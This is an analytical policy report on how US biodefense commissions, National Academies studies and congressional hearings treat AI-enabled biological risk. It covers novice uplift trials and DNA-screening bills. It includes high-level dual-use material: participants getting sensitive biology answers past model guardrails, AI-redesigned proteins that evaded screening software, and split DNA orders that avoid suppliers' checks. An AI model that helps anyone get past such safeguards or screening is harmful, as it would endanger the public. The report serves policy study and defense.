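The commission was called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense when it published its first main report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015). In the preface, the panel named hostile states, terrorists and nature as the sources of danger. Its main complaint was about leadership. It thought biological threats got less attention than other security problems, and it wanted the vice president's office to form national policy and streamline funding, according to *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

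In 2021, the commission revisited the blueprint and picked out the recommendations most relevant to new technology. They covered innovation in general, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other medical defenses), rapid diagnostic tests and better detection of pathogens in the environment. The commission did not mention AI in describing them. The blueprint dates from 2015, years before chatbots could discuss laboratory work, so a warning about them would have been surprising.

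In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense proposed spending about $10 billion a year on 15 kinds of technology, which it believed could end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The report discusses AI under two of them, both times as a defense. For disease surveillance, software would search medical bulletins, livestock reports and social media for early signs of an outbreak and filter out irrelevant information. In forensics, machine learning could help investigators identify engineered DNA and trace it to its maker. The commission complained that forensic methods had made only small advances since the anthrax letters of 2001, while AI had gone from an "AI winter" to an "AI summer".

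The commissioners warned in the same report that biotechnology was making pathogens easier to obtain or modify, but they did not list AI as a cause. They had reason to consider it, since their research questions included how the convergence of technologies would affect biological threats and how to limit the potential for harmful use of new defensive technologies. John T. O'Brien, a member of their staff, had also written a paper in 2020 with Cassidy Nelson on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology, and Nelson helped gather information for the 2021 report. So the commission probably knew about the concern and left it out because it was drawing up a list of things to build.

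### The 2024 blueprint

Three years later, in *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense treated AI mainly as a threat. The tenth of its 36 recommendations is about risks from combining AI with the life sciences.

The commission wrote that AI reduces how much tacit knowledge a person needs for laboratory work, meaning the practical know-how that people pick up by doing a task and seldom write down. AI can help most in designing an organism and somewhat less in building and testing one. Cloud labs could supply much of the missing skill. The commission feared that an attacker might soon design, build and test a pathogen without doing any lab work in person. Three months earlier, the Biotechnology Commission's staff had recommended a national network of cloud labs.

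The two commissions also assessed chatbots differently. The Biotechnology Commission's staff had concluded in January 2024 that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of somebody making a biological weapon. In April the Biodefense Commission wrote that people could already use openly available AI, including large language models, to help develop new pathogens and biological weapons. Both statements could be true, since a tool can give some help without raising the overall risk very much. But the Biodefense Commission's example doesn't support its claim well, because it did not involve a chatbot or a living agent. Researchers had changed a setting in a drug-discovery model and found that it could propose both known and new compounds for chemical weapons, which showed that people could misuse a helpful design tool.

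Recommendation 10 has three steps. Congress would first direct the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Interagency Committee, a federal committee that coordinates AI policy, to identify the risks and regulatory issues. The committee would then develop a framework for assessing the risks and update it every year. Finally, it would write a strategy for reducing the risks, including "regulatory avenues" for restricting dangerous biological research in language models and other AI tools. These duties all fall on the government, and developers would face new requirements only if Congress or an agency later acted on the strategy.

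AI was also a small part of the report. The executive summary highlights six recommendations, on subjects such as White House leadership and indoor air, and none is about AI. Three of the report's 185 action items are about AI. The report opens with an imagined attack on July 4, 2025, in which a genetically modified Nipah virus kills at least 280,000 Americans. The fictional committee chair who recounts the attack blames poor intelligence, late detection and inadequate stockpiles, and never mentions AI.

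The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense did, however, ask for a binding rule on DNA. It wanted Congress to require recipients of federal grants for work with synthetic DNA and RNA to buy their material from suppliers that follow an updated screening framework. The White House science office would revise that framework every four years, and the health department would keep a list of verified suppliers. The rule would not cover buyers who take no federal money. Still, the commission has never proposed a similar legal requirement, with a named agency responsible for it, for testing AI models in its main recommendations.

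The commission changed its technology list accordingly. The last of the 15 items in 2021 was technology to deter and prevent bad actors, mostly AI-assisted forensics. The 2024 version replaced this item with screening of DNA suppliers and their customers. Screening can stop an order before anyone receives the material, while forensics can help punish an attacker afterward, which may discourage others.

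### The threat as the commission saw it in July 2026

The July 2026 update came about a month after a public meeting on AI and biological threats. The commission started from the premise that AI speeds up discovery and design in biology, chemistry and other technical fields almost simultaneously. Developing a dangerous capability once took years of specialized training and a costly laboratory, but the commission wrote that AI shortens the process.

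The commission cited one piece of evidence for each main type of AI tool. For chatbots, it cited controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they could use a leading model. The trials tested the written plans, not whether participants could carry them out. For biological design tools, it cited a 2025 study in which researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening software missed their genetic sequences. This study bears more directly on policy because the United States has relied on this kind of screening for more than two decades, and the commission now considers it increasingly inadequate.

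The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense observed that no federal framework yet requires AI developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. It called the capacity to evaluate such risks a defensive technology in which the country has "woefully underinvested".

The commission also argued that AI can help defenders as much as attackers. AI can review thousands of studies quickly, detect unusual patterns of disease across human, animal and plant records, and speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. It could also help determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The commission therefore described AI both as a 16th priority and as a way to strengthen the other 15.

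### What the commission would fund and what it would require

The commission asked for investment in six areas. Three of them use AI for defense:

- surveillance and forecasting of disease in people, animals, plants and the environment
- diagnostics, the search for medical countermeasures, and planning for emergencies
- forensic tools that help trace a pathogen to a laboratory and distinguish natural sequences from ones that AI designed

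The other three are meant to limit misuse. The first is watermarking and related methods for biological design tools, which would let investigators recognize and trace sequences the tools produced. This would work best for tools that a company runs itself, because someone who downloads a tool may be able to remove the feature. The second is secure facilities for testing models before deployment, including specialized biological models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. The third is screening and monitoring that can adapt to new designs and would cover DNA suppliers, cloud labs and benchtop DNA synthesizers.

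The commission did not estimate what any of this would cost, although it had done so for the original program. It also did not name a lead agency for AI. For the first 15 priorities, a later report, *The Athena Agenda*, identified which government organizations should be responsible, according to the commission's website. An appropriations committee would have little to act on without a cost estimate or a lead agency.

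In the update, the commission proposed no new legal duty for AI companies. It wrote that companies must keep strengthening their guardrails, the limits that make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it did not propose a regulator to check whether they do. It wanted the United States and other countries to develop standard tests of biological capability, repeatable uplift trials and structured red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model. Even if the government paid for all of this, a developer could still release a model without using any of it.

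The commission noted that no framework for mandatory testing exists yet, but it did not endorse creating one. A reader might infer support because the commission listed the gap among the dangers, and the word "yet" suggests that it expects or hopes for a change. One of its endnotes also cites an open letter in favor of mandatory DNA screening. But a testing mandate would need to specify which models it covers, who runs the tests and what result would delay a release, and the commission addressed none of these questions.

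There is a reasonable case for funding tests before requiring them. If the available tests are poor, a law requiring them could make companies spend money on results that show very little, and a passing score might create false confidence. The commission called for better benchmarks and repeatable trials, which implies that the present ones are not good enough. But if testing is voluntary, the developer most likely to skip it is probably the one least interested in safety. Congress could address both problems by funding the tests now and setting a date when they become mandatory, but the commission did not suggest that either.

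The 2024 recommendations went further toward regulation than the 2026 update, because they called for a strategy that would have included looking for ways to restrict AI tools. The type of document may explain some of the difference. In 2024 the commission put AI in its chapter on intelligence, attribution and deterrence, along with the treaty on biological weapons and the rules for laboratories that hold dangerous agents. In 2026 it added AI to a technology program, for which funding is a natural request. The update does not withdraw the earlier recommendations.

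The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that guardrails will not be enough, however much companies improve them, because anyone can download an open-source model, modify it and run it without any company monitoring its use. DNA screening offers a second chance to stop an attacker, but AI-designed sequences can get past traditional screening. The commission concluded that no single measure can close these gaps, so the country needs several at once, from prevention through recovery.

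The Biodefense Commission also wanted government and industry to share information with each other, as they do in cybersecurity. Developers need the government to tell them about biological threats so they can build useful safeguards, and federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to learn what the models can do. The commission left open whether companies would have to provide that access.

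### How the two commissions compare

| | Biotechnology Commission | Biodefense Commission |
|---|---|---|
| View of AI | Mainly a way to speed up American biotechnology, with some risk of misuse | A threat and a defense, with about equal weight in 2026 |
| Preferred instrument | Investment in research and industry; voluntary model assessments in a 2024 staff paper | Risk assessment and strategy in 2024; public investment in 2026 |
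| Lead agency | Commerce Department for safe biotechnology | An interagency AI committee in 2024; none named in 2026 |
| Place of China | The main reason for urgency | A peer or leader in AI in 2024; absent in 2026 |
| Open models | Staff proposed guidance on publishing code and guardrails for public models | Company safeguards cannot control them; test before deployment |
| AI acting without a human attacker | Not discussed in the 2023 and 2024 papers or the 2025 scenarios | Not discussed in the 2026 update |

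The two commissions agree most closely on testing. Both have supported some capacity to assess AI models for biological danger, and neither has proposed requiring developers to submit their models. This shared position is useful to lawmakers who want to build up CAISI or a similar office, but it doesn't help much with the harder question of whether a company could refuse to take part.

The two commissions gave rivalry with China very different weight in their reasoning. In 2024 the Biodefense Commission wrote that the United States should regard China as a peer in AI applications that affect biodefense, or perhaps as already ahead. It also hoped that American advances in health and agriculture would help counter China's Belt and Road investments abroad. But its case for biodefense did not depend on that rivalry, and its 2026 update does not mention China. A lawmaker interested mainly in competition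 will find more to support in the Biotechnology Commission's action plan.

The Biotechnology Commission welcomed cheaper DNA-writing machines, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warned that governing them would become complicated as they spread between countries. It expected companies to make the machines small, cheap, able to print complete genomes, and simple enough for people with no biology experience. If that forecast is right, commercial suppliers will screen a shrinking share of the DNA that people make, and safeguards in the machines will matter more.

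Neither commission has examined what would happen if an AI system pursued a biological task that nobody had given it. In 2024 the Biodefense Commission wanted the government's strategy to address "human monitoring" of AI activities, which could cover such a case, but it did not elaborate. Uplift trials measure how much AI helps people, so the ones the commission called for in 2026 would not detect the risk of an AI system acting alone.

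### Members, advisers and donors

Former officials, experts and staff wrote these reports. The 2024 commissioners included two former health officials, Donna Shalala, once secretary of health and human services, and Margaret Hamburg, who ran the Food and Drug Administration. Most of the others had served in Congress. The outside advisers, whom the commission calls ex officio members, included I. Lewis Libby, the veterinarian William Karesh and Raj Panjabi, who has since become a commissioner. The 2021 and 2024 reports name the commissioners, but the July 2026 update does not. The update shows what the commission as a whole was willing to publish but gives little idea of how strongly any one member feels about AI.

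The commission has always depended on private money. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense listed its sources in 2015 as academia, foundations and industry, and the commission used the same description in 2021. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, handled the commission's funds as its fiscal sponsor until the commission moved to the Atlantic Council. The commissioners thanked their donors in the 2021 and 2024 reports without naming them, so readers cannot tell from those reports whether a donor stood to gain from a recommendation. The names may well be public, because the commission's older website has a separate page for sponsors and donors.

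One objection to this arrangement is that donors or AI companies could shape the commission's agenda. A donor could do so without dictating conclusions, by paying for work on one subject and not another, or for a report on a certain schedule. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense acknowledged in 2021 that it had written the Apollo report under time limits tied to its funding.

The sources cited in the July 2026 update give the objection some support. Its seven endnotes cite ten items, two of which are the commission's own. Of the other eight, three are web pages from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a fourth is the open letter on screening, whose first listed signatory is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. No other AI developer's website is cited. The commission relied on two of the OpenAI pages, both about the company's biology model, for its statement that purpose-built models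 work faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. An independent comparison would be better evidence for that claim than the seller's announcement. The third page, which OpenAI published on the day of the commission's June meeting, is cited in the passage on sharing information and giving federal agencies access to commercial models.

The requests would also suit an AI company fairly well. The government would fund testing facilities, agencies would start using commercial models, and developers would have no new legal duties. Mandatory DNA screening, the subject of the open letter, would mostly impose costs on DNA suppliers and their customers.

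None of this shows that OpenAI or any other company influenced the text, and there is some evidence against it. The commission was already asking for more attention to biological threats in 2015. O'Brien, a staff member, had written about AI in 2020, and the commission published its recommendation on AI two years before the OpenAI pages. In the update, the commission wrote that company guardrails are insufficient and that developers have no federal obligation to test, neither of which favors the industry. It also cited academic work, including a virology test for AI models.

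For the 2021 report, the commission interviewed 66 experts, whose names it published, and held four roundtable discussions. Consulting so many people makes it harder for one of them to steer the result. The interviewees included people from DNA and biotechnology companies such as Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, and from the drugmakers Merck and Takeda, but nobody from a company known for general-purpose AI models. The commission's staff considered the opinions together, and the commission took responsibility for the conclusions. Because the staff did not attribute opinions to the experts' employers, outsiders can see who took part but not whose advice the commission followed. The update on AI has no comparable account of how the commission prepared it.

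## The experiments and testimony behind the claims about AI

Experiments show clearly that AI helps novices answer hard questions about biology. The evidence that it helps them complete laboratory work is much weaker, at least for the models of mid-2025. The Biodefense Commission based its warning about chatbots on trials of written plans, but it didn't name the trials. The Biotechnology Commission requested a study of AI and biology that left out the danger of AI-designed pathogens. At a congressional hearing, one witness asked for new federal powers over a small group of biological AI models, but none of the members quoted from the hearing took up the request.

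### The study the Biotechnology Commission requested

In 2023 the Biotechnology Commission asked the National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the government on science, to study how AI and automated laboratories could strengthen US defense. The commission funded the study through a Defense Department contract. A committee of seven people from national laboratories, universities, the defense industry and research organizations wrote the resulting report, *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025).

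The committee reviewed published research, spoke with scientists and government experts, and drew on a workshop and three expert meetings, but it ran no experiments. Eleven outside reviewers read the draft. The commission had given the committee five topics, including how AI and automation could help prevent the misuse of biotechnology. The committee chose not to examine how much AI adds to the danger. It set aside the use of AI to design new or modified pathogens, partly because another National Academies committee was already studying that subject. The task also called for a restricted addendum, but the public report contains no estimate of AI-enabled biological risk.

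The main recommendation was a national research network called BioCATALYST, which would link AI models, biological data and automated laboratories. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead it. AFCEA, a defense technology association, reported in *Biotechnology Commission Recommends Rapid Research and Development Investment* that the committee expected the network to take eight to ten years to mature. Julie Heng, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told AFCEA that the study and the 2025 action plan had "a lot of synergies". Both identified a shortage of good biological data and discussed automated laboratories.

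The study was more specific about testing AI models than the action plan's 18 top priorities were. In its chapter on misuse, the National Academies committee recommended that the proposed network evaluate AI models before releasing them and use the results to decide who gets access. The network would also verify its users' identities and use AI to improve DNA screening. This advice applied to the network and would not have bound private companies.

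The committee called testing AI models before release a new science that can miss real dangers and raise false alarms. Biological design tools are especially hard to test because a reviewer may need a laboratory experiment to find out what a designed protein does, whereas a chatbot's answer can be judged by reading it. The committee also described the safeguards inside AI models as brittle, particularly when attackers can obtain a copy of the model. These points support the Biodefense Commission's later call for better tests.

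### What the separate risk study found

The other committee's work appeared in March 2025 as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for it, and the Defense Department sponsored it, according to a news release by Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. The committee concentrated on biological design tools and considered three harmful uses of increasing difficulty:

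- **Designing toxins and other single molecules.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **Making a known pathogen more dangerous.** Some tools could model particular features, but scarce data and the complexity of living things limited them.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no data that could train one.

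The committee added that AI design tools do not necessarily make it easier to physically produce a dangerous agent. One of its members later wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as public debate suggested.

These findings give some support to the Biotechnology Commission's priorities. When it published its action plan the following month, it could reasonably have treated an AI-designed pandemic virus as a future danger. But the committee had also recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, prepare for that danger with an "if-then" strategy, in which officials would decide in advance which new datasets or AI abilities should trigger a closer look at the risk. The commission did not name such a strategy in any of its plan's top priorities.

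Part of the committee's assessment was soon out of date. In December 2025, only months after the committee found that no tool could design a new virus, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told a House subcommittee that researchers had made working viruses from complete genomes generated by an AI model (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone could design a human pathogen the same way. But a commission that relies on such a finding has to keep checking whether it still holds, which was the reason for the if-then strategy.

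### The trials behind the claim about weapons plans

In its July 2026 update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense gave no reference for the trials behind its claim that AI helps people with modest scientific backgrounds write stronger weapons plans. The first endnote after the claim cites a study of DNA screening. A later endnote, on uplift trials, cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which is a set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models with expert virologists, not an uplift trial.

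The claim best fits trials that Anthropic ran on its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, both released in the first half of 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials found "notable uplift" in acquiring biological weapons. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

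Zhang and colleagues didn't report the size of the effect. They noted that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, such as 8 to 10 participants, and gave people less time than theirs did. In a group that small, one or two unusually able people can change the average a good deal. Anthropic also tested its own product, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that leads it to restrict a model. The trials justify precaution by a developer, but they are weak evidence for general claims about what people with modest training can do.

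The second half of the commission's sentence is harder to check. The commission wrote that the "gap closed across successive model generations in mere months" but didn't say which gap. It may have meant the gap between novices and experts. It surely didn't mean the gap between people with and without AI, because closing that gap would mean the uplift had disappeared. The commission gave no figures for either gap.

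At least one earlier trial had a different result. In January 2024 the research organization RAND found no statistically significant benefit from AI in planning a biological attack, according to *Bioweapons*, an online research summary by EA Crux Project. That result is now too old to be of much use. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts at which one participant complained that research shaping policy that year had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Officials from the Biotechnology Commission attended, so the commission had heard this objection.

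Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked for the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, then ran a larger study of tasks done on paper and on computers. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, and alternated between working with AI and with ordinary internet resources. The other 47 could program, and each worked under only one of the two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

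The participants were 4.16 times more accurate with AI than without it (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people were not getting as much from the models as they could have. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which supports the Biodefense Commission's view that company guardrails are not enough.

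Participants in the study knew whether they had access to AI, some had experience testing language models, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. The effect is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. The study supports the commission's broad point about knowledge better than the small trials the commission seems to have had in mind, but it involved no laboratory work.

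### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without AI, and the other 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers published the study plan in advance, and the people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

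The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and safety training but no experimental instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory. The AI models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result.

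Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be chance, and with only nine successes in total, Hong and colleagues could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

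AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference met that standard among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

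To get more from these partial results, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 people would have completed such a task without AI, about 28 would with it, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86 percent. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

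As the weeks passed, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it helped less. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

### Why written plans and laboratory work can disagree

| Trial | Task | Result for people with AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Plan a biological attack on paper | No statistically significant gain |
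| Anthropic, 2025 | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | "Notable" gain |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Solve biology problems on paper or a computer | 4.16 times more accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Carry out laboratory work | No significant gain on the core sequence; about 1.4 times the success on a typical task, with wide uncertainty |

Both research teams used leading models from about mid-2025, so newer models don't explain the difference between the two 2026 papers. The tasks are a more likely explanation.

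A chatbot can supply the information that makes up a written plan, and a novice can copy a good answer without fully understanding it. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something looks wrong, which people learn mainly through practice. Videos may have helped with these skills more than chatbots did, which would fit the participants' preference for YouTube.

Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory. A grader may still rate a plan highly despite one wrong detail, but the same error can end an experiment. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models gave participants usable instructions for routine procedures but often made errors in a task that depended on exact genetic sequences. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

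Finally, a trial that counts only the people who finish a long procedure can miss real progress on individual steps. Suppose a procedure has three steps, and people without AI succeed half the time at each of the first two and one time in ten at the last. About 2.5 percent will finish. If AI raises success on the first two steps to 70 percent and doesn't affect the last, about 4.9 percent will finish. In groups of 77, that is about four people instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

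The laboratory trial may understate the danger, because a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with others or already have some training. AI models have also improved since the summer of 2025, and users have had more practice with them. But the trial may also overstate the danger, because the researchers gave everyone a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. The expert meeting in June 2025 had reached a similar view before these results came out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, policymakers should assume neither that impressive answers lead to real ability nor that today's obstacles will last.

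If hands-on laboratory work is the main obstacle for novices, automated laboratories could matter more than better chatbots. Pannu cited the ABC-Bench test, in which the best language models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment. In the same study, code from the models ran in a real laboratory. She also mentioned a $47 million federal contract for an autonomous laboratory. The Biotechnology Commission has promoted such laboratories, and the Biodefense Commission wants to monitor them. None of the trials in the table tested what a novice, or an AI system working alone, could do with one.

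### AI-redesigned proteins and screening software

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cited an October 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues for the claim that AI-redesigned proteins can get past DNA screening. According to the commission's summary, each altered protein also kept its function.

The commission reported the weakness in screening but not the software updates that followed. After developers updated their programs, detection rose to about 97 percent, though gaps remained, according to the EA Crux Project. That figure comes from a secondary summary and deserves some caution. If it is right, the study shows that developers could fix most of a serious weakness in screening.

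The repair doesn't make the commission's recommendation wrong. A program that misses three of every 100 altered sequences still needs customer checks alongside it. New design tools may require further updates, and an update does nothing at a supplier that doesn't screen. The commission's proposal for "adaptive" screening fits this evidence well because it implies that suppliers would keep revising their software.

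Whether the altered proteins still work is a separate question. The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that researchers must make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical use. The study also concerned individual proteins, and the National Academies committee on AI in the life sciences expected AI-designed toxins to cause local harm, not a pandemic. The study therefore strongly supports better screening but provides only weak evidence about pandemic risk.

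### The Biodefense Commission's meeting with AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the Biodefense Commission's public meeting on AI on June 4, 2026, according to Homeland Security Today's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. The commission's director, Asha George, sits on that publication's editorial board, so the article is not fully independent.

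The advance program, the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), listed four panels. The first would bring together AI developers and evaluators to discuss the results of safety tests and how guardrails work. In the second, security experts would consider how AI changes the plans of states, terrorist groups and lone attackers. The third would cover defenses other than DNA screening, including controls on access to powerful AI tools. The fourth would cover computing and automated research equipment, and whether the government and outside evaluators can see enough of the biological risks.

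These were suitable questions for the companies, which know the most about how their models behave and what users try to do with them. The companies also have an interest in how the government responds. In its July update, the commission cited the meeting once, in an endnote on the need for more investment in testing, and attributed no findings to a company's presentation. Readers can't tell from the update what the companies told the commissioners about their test results or whether anyone challenged it. The Atlantic Council did not livestream the meeting but planned to release a recording.

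Both co-chairs called for more government effort when the commission announced its new priority. Tom Ridge, the Republican, told Homeland Security Today that the federal government "is simply not equipped" for such rapid change and that defense would require sustained cooperation with companies. Donna Shalala, the Democrat, warned that AI could help attackers before it helps defenders unless there is "deliberate investment and clear policy". Neither said whether such a policy would include mandatory tests.

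### The House hearing of December 2025

Pannu went further than either commission when she testified before the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on December 17, 2025. She mainly asked Congress to give CAISI the authority to define which biological AI models pose risks to society. She expected few models to meet that definition.

CAISI already worked with leading AI companies to test their chatbots for help with biological threats, but nobody had given biological design tools the same attention. Reporting their own results to CAISI was voluntary for companies. Pannu wanted CAISI to list dangerous abilities, revise the list at least every six months, and develop methods for testing biological models, including before release. The results would lead to standards for reducing the risk. For the most dangerous models, such as a future tool that could reliably design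 working viruses, she suggested that the standards might require developers to withhold the code or the trained model.

She was more concerned about future design tools than about chatbots turning novices into attackers, and her case didn't depend on proof that a chatbot can do that. She feared that the tools could help skilled people make something worse than any existing pathogen, and that AI agents would make the tools easier for others to use. The laboratory trial doesn't address that danger, because its participants were novices and none of the tasks was to design a new virus.

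Pannu acknowledged the proposal's weakest point, which is that experts don't yet agree on which abilities matter most or how to test for them. A developer could reasonably object to rules that depend on tests nobody has perfected. Pannu proposed that CAISI write the list of abilities and develop the tests, and that the rules cover only the few models that warrant them. Whether this would satisfy a skeptic depends on CAISI's ability to keep that group small as more models gained the same abilities.

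Pannu also asked for controls on a narrow set of sensitive pathogen data. She could cite the Biotechnology Commission, which wanted a national Web of Biological Data and, by her account, had endorsed security controls on data that AI could make dangerous. Her proposal has a good basis in the National Academies' findings. If a lack of data is one of the main things preventing AI tools from designing a virus, a large public collection could remove that obstacle. The same data could help researchers develop vaccines, so Pannu wanted approved scientists to have access to the most sensitive material in secure computing environments.

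She also asked for updated laboratory safety rules and for legislation on DNA synthesis. The existing laboratory guidelines assume that a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change, and she wanted the National Institutes of Health to specify when a human expert would review AI-generated designs. More than 30 DNA suppliers had already promised to screen orders, but she argued that voluntary promises let less careful competitors undercut those suppliers. She asked Congress to put one agency in charge of a screening requirement for all suppliers and equipment makers.

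In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, Representative Dan Crenshaw of Texas asked how AI could help identify biological threats, and Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early signs of misuse. John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who chaired the hearing, said the government should keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate. Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which parts of President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research would stop threats, and what else Congress should do. Pannu replied that Congress could make DNA screening mandatory nationwide.

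All four are Republicans, and the committee's Republican majority chose the excerpts, which show some Republican interest in the subject. Fulcher, a conservative, was willing to ask about further action, but he didn't endorse a mandate, and none of the quoted members took up the request for CAISI. Because the excerpts include no Democrats, they can't show whether the parties agreed.

### The House Science Committee's hearings

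The House Science Committee has moved toward asking about biotechnology's risks as well as promoting it. *House Hearing Explores the Future of Biotech* (Kuo, 2025) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, called for a "new golden age of innovation" in biotechnology at a hearing in June 2025. The title of the committee's next relevant hearing, on September 16, 2026, referred to both biosecurity and securing American leadership "in a Global Race".

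Before the September hearing, Babin and Rich McCormick, the Republican chairman of the oversight subcommittee, wrote to the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They asked how the agencies were advancing US leadership while protecting against biosecurity risks, according to the House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*. The congressional news service Legis1 reported that the committee had also asked agencies whether they had carried out the Biotechnology Commission's recommendations and whether they needed new powers or money. These questions show that the commission's work gave lawmakers a standard for judging agencies, but not which recommendations the chairmen supported.

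*Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*, a page from the House Science Committee's Democrats, lists the witnesses as Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. Franz and Hodges work at right-of-center think tanks, so concern about biosecurity was not confined to one side's experts. Emilia Sykes of Ohio and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrats on the subcommittee and full committee, were listed for opening statements. Participation by both parties suggests that they consider the subject worth a hearing, but it doesn't show that they agree on a remedy.

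DNA screening has the clearest bipartisan support in this testimony. Pannu credited both the Biden and Trump administrations with steps toward it, and she urged Congress to act on a Republican president's request by requiring it nationwide. She had no comparable support from either party to cite for giving CAISI authority over biological models.

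## Bills on DNA screening, biosecurity oversight and AI model testing

Six weeks after Pannu urged Congress to make DNA screening mandatory, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a Senate bill that would do so. It had not become law by mid-November 2026. In July 2026, the House passed a narrower bill to improve screening methods without requiring suppliers to use them. Both bills address AI-enabled biological risk when someone orders DNA, and neither would place a duty on AI developers.

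### What S. 3741 would require of DNA suppliers

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on January 29, 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to write binding rules on DNA screening.

The rules would apply to any company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to buyers in the United States, even if the company is based abroad. They would also apply to companies that sell DNA-writing machines to US buyers, including resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. They would not cover firms that sell only to foreign customers or firms that resell DNA somebody else made. The bill doesn't specify whether a supplier with both US and foreign customers must run the same checks on its foreign orders.

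Suppliers would have to screen for every entry on a list of "sequences of concern", which the commerce secretary would draw up after consulting other agencies, companies and academics. The secretary would have to set up a fast procedure for adding entries provisionally, and the public could suggest additions. Suppliers would also have to verify their customers' identities and whether they have a legitimate purpose.

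The bill is also meant to prevent split orders, in which an attacker divides a dangerous gene into pieces and buys each one from a different company so that no supplier sees the whole. Suppliers would send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, in a form that protects customers' privacy, and the system would look for pieces that belong together. But a supplier would send this information only if it had recognized a piece as a potential sequence of concern, so information about pieces that look harmless on their own might never reach the system.

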